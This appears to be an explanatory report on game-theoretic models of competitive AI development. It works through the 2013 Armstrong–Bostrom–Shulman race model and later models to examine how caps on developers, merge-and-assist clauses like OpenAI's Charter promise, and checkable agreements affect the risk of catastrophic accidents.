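# Coordination remedies for accident risk in AI race models

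## Why do race models treat AI accidents as a coordination failure?

A race model is a mathematical model in which several developers, which may be companies, laboratories or states, compete to reach a powerful AI first, and each can gain speed by giving up safety. Since at least 2013, researchers have built such models to study the worry that competition pushes developers into risks they would all rather avoid. The accident in these models, called the disaster, usually destroys what every developer hoped to gain.

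*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from a call that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made in September 2026 to slow the development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes an objection within the industry that a laboratory which slows down may lose its commercial lead to a rival. If this objection holds, changing the competition is part of the remedy for accidents. Proposals include fewer competitors, a trailing developer that stops and helps the leader, a single joint project, a shared prize, paid-for safety work, and agreements that the parties can check.

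The models help to show how each remedy would act. Their numbers illustrate mechanisms and are not estimates of real risk.

### The 2013 model

Most of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that *AI and Society* published in 2016.

Each of n developers has a capability c, a number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A developer's score is c − s, so each unit of safety slows the developer by one unit. The developer with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that developer's s and otherwise causes a disaster. The race is then over, so the other developers' safety levels don't affect whether there is a disaster.

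A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a developer does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which reuses the model, gives the example of e = 0.4, where a developer regards a rival's success as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. A developer can have high enmity without being hostile, for example if it would lose a winner-take-all market to its rival.

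The remaining quantity, µ, measures how much capability matters relative to corner-cutting in deciding who wins. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and skimping on safety gives little advantage. When µ is close to 0, the developers are almost evenly matched, so a small cut in safety can determine the winner.

Suppose first that no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which route led there. The developers' choices are predicted by a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Because the developers are all equally ignorant, they all choose the same safety level s, and each of the n developers wins with probability 1/n.

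Now let one developer cut its safety by a small amount ε while the others stay at s.

1. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ.
2. A win is worth s on average, because the AI works with probability s. A rival's win is worth s(1 − e). Winning in the rival's place is therefore worth the difference, se, and the cut brings an expected gain of ε × se/µ.
3. With probability 1/n the developer would have won anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The cut costs it ε × 1/n.
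4. In equilibrium the gain and the cost balance, so se/µ = 1/n.

Solving for s gives

s = µ/(en), or 1 if µ/(en) is larger than 1.

The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), and it falls to zero once µ reaches en. When safety is above its equilibrium level, teams gain more than they lose by cutting it, so they all cut until it falls back to that level, and they all add safety when it is below. The gain from a cut also grows with s, so the incentive to cut is strongest when every team is safe, because winning is then worth most.

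Armstrong and colleagues solved two further cases. Under private information, each developer knows only its own capability, x. Under public information, every developer knows every other's capability as well, and the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's capability margin over the runner-up.

| Developers know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
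| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise the same expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

With two developers and enmity 1, the probability of disaster at µ = 1 is 50 percent with no information, 67 percent with private information and 67 percent with public information. At µ = 2, the probabilities are 0, 33 and 42 percent. More knowledge raises the risk in these cases because a developer that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. The first row of the table also shows safety falling as n grows, though with private information, adding developers can raise or lower safety.

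### Why nobody moves first

If all developers choose the same safety level s, each has an expected payoff of s × (1 − e(n − 1)/n). For given n and e, this payoff rises with s, so any developer that could set one safety level for the whole field would choose complete safety.

The two-developer example with µ = 1 and e = 1 shows why developers don't choose complete safety even though both would benefit. In equilibrium, both choose a safety level of s = 0.5 and each expects a payoff of 0.25. With complete safety on both sides, each would expect 0.5. But if one developer then lowered its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 59.5 percent and its payoff from 0.5 to about 0.54, while its rival's payoff would fall to about 0.41. If one developer instead raised its safety from the equilibrium level of 0.5 to 0.6, their combined payoff would rise, but its own would fall from 0.25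 to 0.243 while its rival's rose to almost 0.30.

When a developer cuts its safety by ε, it gains ε × se/µ from a better chance of winning. Its rivals together lose the same amount, because someone will win in any case, so the transfer cancels out for the group. The group is left with the added risk of disaster, from which the developer loses ε/n and its rivals lose (1 − e) × ε × (n − 1)/n. Economists use the term "externality" for a harm or benefit to others that someone ignores when making a choice. A developer in this model ignores both the chance of winning that it takes from its rivals and their share of the disaster.

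The accident is a coordination failure in this sense, though the term is slightly loose. In the 2013 model, when µ is below en, complete safety by every developer is not an equilibrium, because a developer that fully trusted its rivals to be safe would still cut its own safety. The term can suggest instead that the developers are stuck in a bad equilibrium and could reach a good one nearby with a little mutual trust.

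In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied the model's idea to AI companies. They called responsible development a collective action problem, in which all would do better by cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting. They noted that the problem may not arise, because it requires at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and late entrants to a market often do well.

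### Accidents that hurt one developer and accidents that hurt all

Everything so far assumes that a disaster ruins the losers' prospects as well as the winner's. Bova and colleagues point out that a serious accident followed by a complete ban on the technology would have this effect, even if the world survived. In many industrial accidents, by contrast, the careless firm loses its product, its money or its licence, and its competitors carry on.

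A small change to the 2013 model, which Armstrong and colleagues did not make, isolates the effect of sharing the accident. In the changed version, a disaster ruins only the winner, and the losers receive 1 − e whether or not the winner's AI works. Winning in a rival's place is then worth s − (1 − e) instead of se, and the same balancing of gain and loss gives s = µ/n + 1 − e, again with a ceiling of 1. With two developers and µ and e both at 0.5, safety is 0.75 when the accident is private and 0.5 when it is shared. Safety is lower in the shared case because a developer that loses to a reckless rival also suffers the rival's accident, and so has more reason to try to be first.

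Private and shared accidents also call for different remedies. Society can deal with private accidents one firm at a time. A firm that cuts corners loses customers and has to pay damages and fines. Askell and colleagues think these pressures explain why drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They add that the threat of liability is much weaker when a harm is too large for a company or its insurer to cover. A shared disaster is the extreme case, since there may be nobody left to collect from. A developer also cannot protect itself by being careful, because a rival may cause the accident that ruins it. This is why researchers are interested in remedies that change the behaviour of several developers at once.

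Accidents can call for a joint remedy even when they harm only the developer that ignored safety. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race in which only that developer suffers the setback, and in which developers copy whichever strategy earns more. They considered a short race for a large final prize, with careless developers working 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. When the risk of a setback was between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would have done better if all were safe, but imitation made almost everyone unsafe. Below that range, speed was worth the risk even for the group, while above it the fear of a setback was enough to keep developers safe. Spreading the loss to careful developers did not change the range, because a careful developer facing a careless one has already lost the prize and has little left to lose in an accident. In long races, where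 income along the way matters more than the final prize, spreading the loss did make careless conduct more common.

The contest for the prize can produce the dilemma by itself, and a shared accident makes it worse in some settings and leaves it unchanged in others. Gan separates the two forces. In his model, each of N laboratories runs its own development, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the stakes of all. The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe strikes, given that none has struck yet. A laboratory deciding alone counts only 1/N of the hazard that its speed adds. When three laboratories race, each accepts a month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.083. If one rule set the pace for all three, the threshold would be 0.0025. Of the 0.083, the wish for earlier profits accounts for 0.0025, the uncounted hazard for another 0.005, and the contest for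 0.075. The last figure deserves some suspicion because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into research, which makes the decomposition more useful than the proportions.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a disaster, however large, would not deter developers from racing, because it enters every player's payoff identically and so cancels out when each one compares waiting with deploying. That conclusion does not hold in the 2013 model, where enmity (e) is the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster. A worse disaster therefore lowers e, which raises safety. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that a higher hazard favours slowing down over racing. The difference seems to depend on whether a developer's own choice alters the danger it faces. Where it does,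 fear of a disaster can make developers more careful, though the externalities still leave them less careful than they would all like.

### What each remedy changes

The formula s = µ/(en) gives a convenient place to put the remedies.

| Remedy | Quantity it changes | How it acts in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer competitors, or one joint project | Number of developers, n | Each developer is more likely to win anyway, so a cut in safety costs it more |
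| A trailing developer stops and helps the leader | Number still racing, and the leader's margin Δ | The leader has less need to gamble to stay ahead |
| A shared prize | Enmity, e | Winning in a rival's place is worth less |
| Paid-for safety work | Speed lost per unit of safety | Halving the loss has the same effect as doubling µ |
| Control over what rivals can see | Information | The race moves to a different row of the earlier table |
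| Agreements that the parties can check | Ability to commit | Developers can hold a level of safety that is not an equilibrium |

Armstrong and colleagues proposed several of these themselves, including mergers, joint projects, and measures to build trust between nations and groups. They saw little hope of changing µ directly, since the technology largely determines it, but thought that funders could favour lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

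The last row of the table differs from the others because an agreement need not change n, e or µ. Developers that promise one another complete safety still have the same reasons to cut it, and in the two-developer example the first to break the promise still gains. The agreement therefore needs a penalty for breaking it, or a way for the other developers to find out and respond before the race is over.

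## Would fewer competitors make an accident less likely?

The most direct way to change a race is to have fewer developers in it. Governments could license only a few, or let only a few buy large amounts of computing power, and developers could also merge. Whether this would lower the risk depends on how the number of rivals affects what a developer gains by cutting safety and how much of the added danger it bears itself. The models differ on both effects.

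### More rivals in the 2013 model

When no developer knows anyone's capability, and enmity and µ are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent with two developers and 80 percent with five. A small cut in safety raises a developer's chance of winning by the same amount in both races. The added risk deters it less in the larger race, because the cut can cause a disaster only if that developer wins, and a developer with four rivals wins only a fifth of the time.

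The gain stays the same only because Armstrong and colleagues made all capabilities up to µ equally likely. If capability instead follows an exponential distribution, it has no upper limit and very capable developers are rare. The gain from a cut in safety then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as the loss does, so the number of developers no longer affects the solution. Safety equals average capability divided by enmity. With an average capability of 0.5 and enmity of 1, the risk is 50 percent whether there are two developers or fifty. Armstrong and colleagues did not try this variant, and it is hard to say which distribution describes AI developers better, so the rise from 50 to 80 percent is less robust than it looks.

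When every developer knows the others' capabilities, adding developers narrows the average gap between the leader and the runner-up. With n developers, the gap averages µ/(n + 1), so at µ = 1 it is a third with two developers and a sixth with five. At enmity 1, the risk of an accident rises from 67 percent with two developers to 83 percent with five.

With private information, where each developer knows only its own capability, adding developers can raise or lower the risk. At enmity 0.5, going from two developers to five raises the probability of disaster from 56 to 72 percent when µ = 1, but lowers it from 2.1 to 0.5 percent when µ = 6.

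The order reverses because a developer in this version takes risks only if its capability is below a threshold, en − e + 1. The threshold is 1.5 with two developers and 3 with five, so a developer of a given capability may take more risk when it has more competitors. But the most capable developer always wins, so a disaster can happen only if every developer is below the threshold. At µ = 6, each of two developers has a one in four chance of falling below 1.5, and both do so in 6.3 percent of races. Each of five developers has an even chance of falling below 3, but all five do so in only 3.1 percent of races. In these races, the best of five is usually closer to the threshold than the best of two, so it takes less risk. Its AI fails one time in six, compared with one in three for the best of two.

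At enmity 0.5, the risks with two and five developers are equal near µ = 3.8, where both are about 5 percent. At enmity 1, they are equal near µ = 7.3, where both are about 2.5 percent. So having more developers reduces the risk only where the race is already fairly safe. Armstrong and colleagues thought that dividing teams would be useful only in very specific situations and would require some way to stop the divided teams from recalling one another's capabilities.

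### When two rivals are the worst case

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two competitors are more dangerous than any larger number. In his model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrain its AI, for example by limiting what the AI may do independently. Looser restraints make the AI stronger, but an AI loosened beyond a certain limit causes a catastrophe for everyone. The limit is unknown and the same for all developers, so the least restrained AI determines the risk. If no catastrophe happens, the developers compete for a prize. Each developer's chance of winning is its AI's strength raised to the power α, divided by the sum of that quantity across all developers. When α is large, a slight advantage in strength is nearly decisive.

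In equilibrium, all developers choose the same level of restraint. A developer that is more careful than its least careful rival reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it relaxes its restraint to match that rival's. None relaxes further because each fears being the one that crosses the limit.

The gain from going a little further is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This is 0.25 with two developers and 0.16 with five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest when there are more rivals to beat. The danger hardly changes, since a catastrophe costs a developer its own survival however many others die with it. If the risk rises in proportion to looseness, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

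1 / (1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)),

where π is the value of winning, measured against a loss of 1 from a catastrophe. With π = 0.1 and α = 30, the formula gives 42 percent with two developers, 39 percent with three, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten.

Polborn's model disagrees with the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues because the two make different assumptions about who can cause the accident. In the 2013 model only the winner can, so with more rivals, a developer is less likely to win and has less reason to fear its own recklessness. Polborn assumes that every developer ends up with an AI in use, so a reckless developer is in danger even if it loses the contest. The 2013 assumption suits a race that ends when the first powerful AI appears. Polborn's suits a market where several developers run comparable systems at once, which is closer to how the leading companies compete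 today.

Polborn's result depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that developers settle on the safest equilibrium. Polborn argues that they naturally would, but the lowest possible restraint by everyone is also an equilibrium for any number of developers, because a single careful developer cannot lower the risk. The second is that the prize is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe. If it is worth more (π above 1), adding a third developer to a race of two raises the risk.

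The common limit matters most because it means that a fifth AI with the same restraints as the other four adds no danger. If each AI instead had a separate chance of causing a catastrophe, and the developers kept the restraints they choose in Polborn's model, the total risk would be 66 percent with two developers and 85 percent with five.

### Racing when the goal is worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the case for fewer competitors. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed and less into safety. In the model, AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely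 to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, even for the firm that gets there. Firms still race above that number. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

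An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −3, and the probability of catastrophe is 30 percent. Even a firm that is certain to win if there is no catastrophe expects 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. But a firm that stays out while others race expects −0.9, because it cannot win and would still suffer the catastrophe. If it joins and has a one in four chance of winning absent a catastrophe, it expects about −0.73. It would do better to stay out only if its entry raised the probability of catastrophe from 30 percent to more than 35 percent. Every firm would prefer that nobody raced, which would be worth 0 to each, but no firm can stop the race by leaving.

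A cap on the number of firms could therefore make each firm a little more careful and, if it brought the field below the critical number, make reaching AGI worthwhile again for the firm that did so. The critical number also determines whether giving each firm more resources makes AGI more or less dangerous.

The two models reach opposite conclusions largely because they treat resources differently. In Polborn's earlier model, a developer that shows restraint gives up only some strength in the contest. In the later one, firms fund both safety and speed from one limited budget, and a larger field divides that budget into smaller pieces.

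### Three laboratories and an 18-month race

Gan's model follows a race month by month through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory has its own computing power, which doubles every six months. The laboratory devotes a fixed 5 percent to safety research, decides what share to use for making its AI more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

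A laboratory can have an accident with the system it already runs or while training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge accumulates with time and reduces both risks. A laboratory that goes slowly therefore knows more at each stage, but it also spends longer exposed to the risk from its current system. In Gan's calibration, the extra knowledge usually outweighs the longer exposure, so delay lowers the overall risk.

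The main figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. In that example, three companies at full speed complete the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range and calls the whole calibration illustrative. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5. A laboratory a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win 55 percent of the time.

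Gan calls the reduction in hazard that makes a laboratory accept a month's delay its hurdle. With N laboratories, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The discount rate r, 0.0025, is the share of its profits' value that a laboratory loses by earning them a month later. Because a laboratory counts only 1/N of the hazard it adds, a month's delay must remove N times as much hazard to offset this loss, which gives Nr. The rest of the formula represents the incentive to compete for the prize. The sensitivity κ, about 0.075, measures how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning. Each laboratory has N − 1 rivals to take the prize from, and π is now the prize's share of the laboratories' total potential gain. This share is a half with three laboratories and falls as more join, but more slowly than the number of rivals rises.

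| Laboratories | Hurdle | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.106 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 0.125 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Research rises much faster than the hurdle because, once a laboratory is moving quickly, going faster adds only slightly more hazard for each month it saves. When there are four laboratories, they put everything into research except the 5 percent for safety. A fifth laboratory doesn't change the risk, but only because the others have nothing left to divert to research.

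Removing one of three laboratories would lower the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. A single limit on research speed that bound all three would lower it about three times as much, by 69 points to 6 percent.

The probabilities in the table depend on Gan's odd assumption that the total hazard at any given speed stays constant as laboratories join, so each existing laboratory becomes less dangerous when a new one appears. He assumes this to isolate how the number of laboratories affects incentives. He also tries the more natural assumption that each laboratory adds a fixed hazard of its own. A laboratory then takes into account the same fraction of its hazard however many rivals it has, and the discounting part of the hurdle stays at 3r.

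If the hazard per laboratory is fixed, the incentive to race is strongest with three competitors. Beyond three, each laboratory's chance of winning becomes so small that what it would keep without winning matters more. Gan's formula puts the hurdle at 0.075 with two laboratories, 0.083 with three, 0.080 with four and 0.075 with five, so five laboratories race exactly as hard as two. But more laboratories could have an accident, and in Gan's calculations the total risk rises with each laboratory added, from one to five. He reports this as a numerical finding for his calibration and does not prove it in general.

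A cap on the number of developers can reduce the risk of an accident even if it doesn't make them more careful. If three of five laboratories were removed and the other two kept racing as hard as before, there would still be fewer places where an accident could happen.

### Firms that wait for a rival to go first

All these models assume that a developer wants to be early. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe conditions under which competition makes firms wait instead. In their model, two firms each have an AI that may be unsafe. A firm can deploy in the first of two periods, which reveals to everyone whether its AI is safe, or it can wait and run tests that catch only some unsafe systems. If the two AIs use similar technology, a firm that waits also learns about its own system from what happens to its rival's.

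The firm that waits gets this information but loses market share, because the firm that goes first keeps more than half the market if its AI is safe. Suppose the two firms' AIs are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 59 percent chance of being unsafe, and tests catch 80 percent of unsafe systems. Suppose also that one period's profit from the whole market and the liability for an unsafe AI both equal 1, that both periods count equally, and that the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. Under the formulas of Choi and colleagues, a firm that goes first alone expects a profit of 0.07, while its rival expects 0.16 by watching. If both wait, each expects 0.10. Neither firm therefore goes first, although their combined profit would be 0.23 if one did and is 0.20 when both wait, a result Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry.

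A larger reward for being early reverses the outcome. If the first mover keeps 90 percent of the market and the chance of an unsafe AI is 62 percent, both firms deploy early, even though together they would earn more by waiting.

Choi and colleagues' finding of "insufficient entry" is weaker evidence against a cap on the number of firms than the term suggests. Their model always has two firms, so it covers when firms deploy but not how many there should be. They also measure the shortfall in entry against the firms' joint profit rather than the benefit to society. When the harm to society is very large and the two periods count about equally, they find that nobody should deploy early, so two firms that each wait for the other are doing what is best for society. A firm in the model can also withdraw an unsafe AI after the first period and end the damage, which is impossible for a disaster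 that ruins everyone at once.

In the model, rivalry does not always speed developers up. Where one developer's accidents are visible and survivable, the others have a reason to hold back and watch. A cap on the number of developers would remove that reason if it removed the developer they were watching.

### Imposing a cap and choosing the survivors

A government could require a licence to train an AI with more than a set amount of computing power, and issue only a few. It could also restrict who may buy or rent that much computing power. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the best policy may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can work on safety as well as speed.

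A national cap would cover only some of the competitors. If six developers were racing and four of them were in a country that issued only two licences, four developers would remain in the race. In the 2013 model with no information, and with enmity and µ both set to 1, the risk of an accident would fall from 83 to 75 percent. A worldwide cap of two developers would lower it to 50 percent.

Restricting computing power also conflicts with Choi and colleagues' recommendation to widen access to it, particularly for academic researchers. They argue that a greater variety of approaches would make it less likely that all AIs share the same flaw. They also cite the concern in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 30 governments, that a few dominant models could become single points of failure. If banks, hospitals and power companies all relied on one of two surviving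 AI models, a fault in that model could disrupt all of them at once, a kind of accident that race models leave out.

When capabilities are public in the 2013 model, the leader's safety depends only on its margin over the runner-up, so removing other developers lowers the risk only if it widens that margin. A regulator would probably license the developers that are furthest ahead, but with five developers and µ and enmity at 1, keeping the best two leaves the margin unchanged and the risk at 83 percent. Removing just the runner-up would double the average margin and lower the risk to 67 percent, even with four developers still in the race.

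In Polborn's model, whether excluding a developer reduces the risk of an accident depends on which one is excluded. Only the developer that most values winning, relative to its fear of a catastrophe, affects the level of restraint that all of them settle on. With three developers and α = 30, where two developers value winning at 0.05 and one at 0.1, the risk is 39 percent. Excluding one of the two more cautious developers raises the risk to 42 percent, while excluding the most eager one lowers it to 27 percent. A regulator would struggle to observe this eagerness, and an auction of licences would tend to select for it, because the developers that most want to win would bid the most.

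Developers would also compete for the licence itself. If a government announced that it would license whoever led the field on a certain date, every developer would have a new reason to hurry until then.

The objection that a cap would protect incumbents follows from the same calculation. In Gan's calibration, going from three laboratories to two would multiply a surviving laboratory's expected payoff by about 2.3. The lower risk of catastrophe accounts for more of that increase than having one fewer rival for the prize. The survivors would therefore favour a cap whether they cared about safety or only about market share, so a regulator could infer little about their motives from their support. Bueno de Mesquita offered a more charitable view to UChicago Harris, saying that firms may support industry-wide rules because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace.

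Capping the number of competitors might give the remaining companies too much influence. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, argued that racing already leads the largest AI providers to lobby for deregulation and create their own standards. This is a single opinion, but a cap would give those providers more to protect and leave fewer competitors to oppose them. Choi and colleagues likewise worry that a few companies may steer AI research while independent researchers have little say.

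The models do not measure what customers would lose if there were fewer competitors. Gan's leaves out prices and demand, and Dziuda acknowledges that competition often benefits consumers and encourages innovation. A regulator would have to weigh those losses against the effect on accident risk. The size of that effect depends on assumptions about how accidents happen, and in Polborn's model those assumptions also determine whether the risk rises or falls. The number of developers may also fall without a cap. Choi and colleagues note that the cost of building the most advanced AI models is rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer developers over time.

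## What happens if a trailing developer stops and helps the leader?

A government cap forces developers out of the race, but a trailing developer can also leave by choice. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-minded rival that was close to success and to help it instead. This is the best-known example of a merge-and-assist clause. In the 2013 model, such a promise can make everyone better off, including the developer that gives up. It works only if the right developer stops and the leader believes that developer will stay out.

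### OpenAI's promise

The promise is part of OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018. Clark (2018), testifying to Congress for OpenAI that month, described the Charter as governing how the organisation approaches its mission.

In its Charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety precautions. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

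OpenAI did not define "value-aligned". A rival might qualify because it shares OpenAI's stated aim of benefiting all of humanity, or because it builds AI that reliably does what people intend. It is also unclear whether a developer shows that it is safety-conscious by its record, its published policies or its promises.

OpenAI did not name anyone to judge how close a rival is. Developers keep much of their progress secret, and a leader that wanted help would have a reason to exaggerate its chances. An earlier trigger for stopping prevents corner-cutting over more of the race, but it also makes developers more likely to misjudge who is ahead.

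The third gap is that OpenAI did not define "assistance" or "stop competing." Assistance could mean handing over computing power, lending staff, sharing safety research or keeping out of the way. "Stop competing" could mean that OpenAI would only stop training new models, or that it would also stop selling existing ones. OpenAI left these details to an agreement that the two developers would have to negotiate when the leader was already near success and had the least need to bargain.

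### A race with three developers

A developer can't stop and help the leader without knowing who the leader is, so the clause fits the version of the 2013 model with public information. Accident risk is higher in that version than when nobody knows anyone's capability, which is where the model's risk is lowest.

This example applies the formula of Armstrong and colleagues to numbers invented for this report. Three developers have capabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety equals its margin over the runner-up divided by enmity, which is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

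The leader settles at a safety level of 0.2 because going higher would give the runner-up a reason to overtake. To win, the runner-up must choose a safety level more than 0.1 below the leader's. If the leader is at 0.2, the runner-up has to go below 0.1, so winning is worth just under 0.1 to it. Losing is worth 0.1, because the leader's AI works one time in five and the runner-up values that success at 0.5, so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.3, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.2, which is better than the 0.15 it would get by losing.

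Now suppose the runner-up leaves. The leader's closest remaining rival has a capability of 0.3, so the leader's margin grows to 0.5 and its safety rises to 1. The runner-up's payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the leader's from 0.2 to 1. The third developer's payoff also rises from 0.1 to 0.5, although it has done nothing.

If the third developer leaves instead, nothing changes, because the leader's margin over the runner-up is still 0.1. A promise to stop helps only when it comes from the leader's closest rival.

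The effect of the runner-up stopping also depends on how far behind it the third developer is. If the third developer were at 0.6 instead of 0.3, the runner-up's exit would raise the leader's safety from 0.2 to only 0.4, and the runner-up's payoff would reach 0.2. If the third developer were at 0.69, safety would rise only to 0.22. When several developers are close behind the leader, one of them stopping alone adds almost nothing to the leader's safety.

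Enmity determines whether the runner-up would want to leave at all.

| Enmity | Leader's safety if the runner-up races | Leader's safety if it leaves | Runner-up's payoff if it races | Runner-up's payoff if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At an enmity of 0.1, the leader is already fully safe, so the runner-up's departure would not reduce the risk. At an enmity of 1, it would lower the probability of disaster from 90 to 50 percent, but the runner-up would gain nothing because it regards the leader's success as no better than a disaster. The runner-up gains most from leaving when enmity is between these two levels.

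OpenAI's condition that the rival be value-aligned makes its promise easier to keep, since a developer presumably minds such a rival's success less than others'. But the condition also excludes the most hostile pairs, such as laboratories in enemy states, where the leader takes the greatest risks. Shared values also don't guarantee low enmity, because two companies may want the same things for humanity and still stand to lose a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars to each other.

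So far the benefit has come entirely from stopping. Help could add something when enmity is high. At an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.625 after the runner-up stops. If the runner-up's staff and computers then raised the leader's capability by 0.3, its margin over the third developer would grow to 0.8, and the leader could adopt complete safety.

### Coming back into the race

Once the leader has become safe, the runner-up can gain by breaking its promise to stop and help. A leader with a capability of 0.8 and complete safety has a score of −0.2. A runner-up with a capability of 0.7 could return with a safety level just under 0.9, win, and expect a payoff of about 0.9, compared with 0.5 if it kept its promise. The former leader's payoff would fall from 1 to about 0.45.

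A surprise return would cause a disaster only about one time in ten, which is far better than the original race. The greater danger is that the leader expects the runner-up to return and therefore doesn't raise its safety. The leader's safety then stays at 0.2, and the runner-up gets the same 0.1 as if it had never made the promise. The runner-up would therefore be better off if it could make its return impossible.

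The problem does not depend on the particular numbers. If the leader is fully safe, returning to the race is worth 1 − Δ to the runner-up, where Δ is the margin between them, and staying out is worth 1 − e. The runner-up therefore gains by returning whenever e is larger than Δ, which is exactly when the leader cuts its safety in the original race. The result is similar when the runner-up's departure makes the leader safer but not completely safe. So in this model, a promise that the runner-up can freely take back fails in every race where it could have helped.

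The surest way to rule out a return is for the runner-up to give up the means of racing. In the example, its capability would have to fall from 0.7 to 0.3 before returning was no better for it than staying out. The runner-up can give up less if the leader receives what it gives up. A transfer of 0.2 would raise the leader to 1.0 and lower the runner-up to 0.5, and with a gap of 0.5 the runner-up would gain nothing by returning. This assumes that capability can be transferred without loss, which is optimistic for two organisations with different software and habits.

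Help can make the runner-up's promise to stop believable as well as useful, but only if it makes returning to the race harder. The runner-up loses the computer chips it sells to the leader and the researchers who take permanent jobs there. If it shares research, it keeps its own knowledge. Lending staff might even make a return easier, because they could learn the leader's methods and bring them home. A developer that handed over everything would in effect have merged with the leader.

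A contract could also penalize the runner-up for returning to the race. The penalty would have to be at least 0.4, the difference between 0.9 and 0.5, and it is hard to see how a court could impose a fine on that scale. The winner might be rich enough to pay any fine, and after a disaster there might be no court to collect it. A court could order the runner-up to stop before it won, but if the leader is within two years of success, the court might not rule before the race ends.

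Instead of making the runner-up's exit irreversible, the leader could watch for a return and respond to it. If the leader saw the runner-up start again and cut its own safety back to 0.2, the runner-up would end up with 0.1 instead of 0.5, so it would have no reason to return. This works only if the leader can react before the runner-up finishes. It also relies on a threat to bring back the original danger, which would be a poor safeguard if the leader mistook an innocent project for a return.

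### Help for a reckless leader

A promise of help also changes what developers do before anyone stops. If everyone in the example races to the end, being the leader is worth 0.2 and being the runner-up 0.1, a difference of 0.1. If everyone expects the runner-up to stop, the two positions are worth 1 and 0.5, a difference of 0.5. Developers then gain five times as much from being the leader rather than the runner-up, so they have more reason to take risks to get the lead. The 2013 model cannot show how much harm this would do, because it takes the developers' capabilities, and therefore their order, as given.

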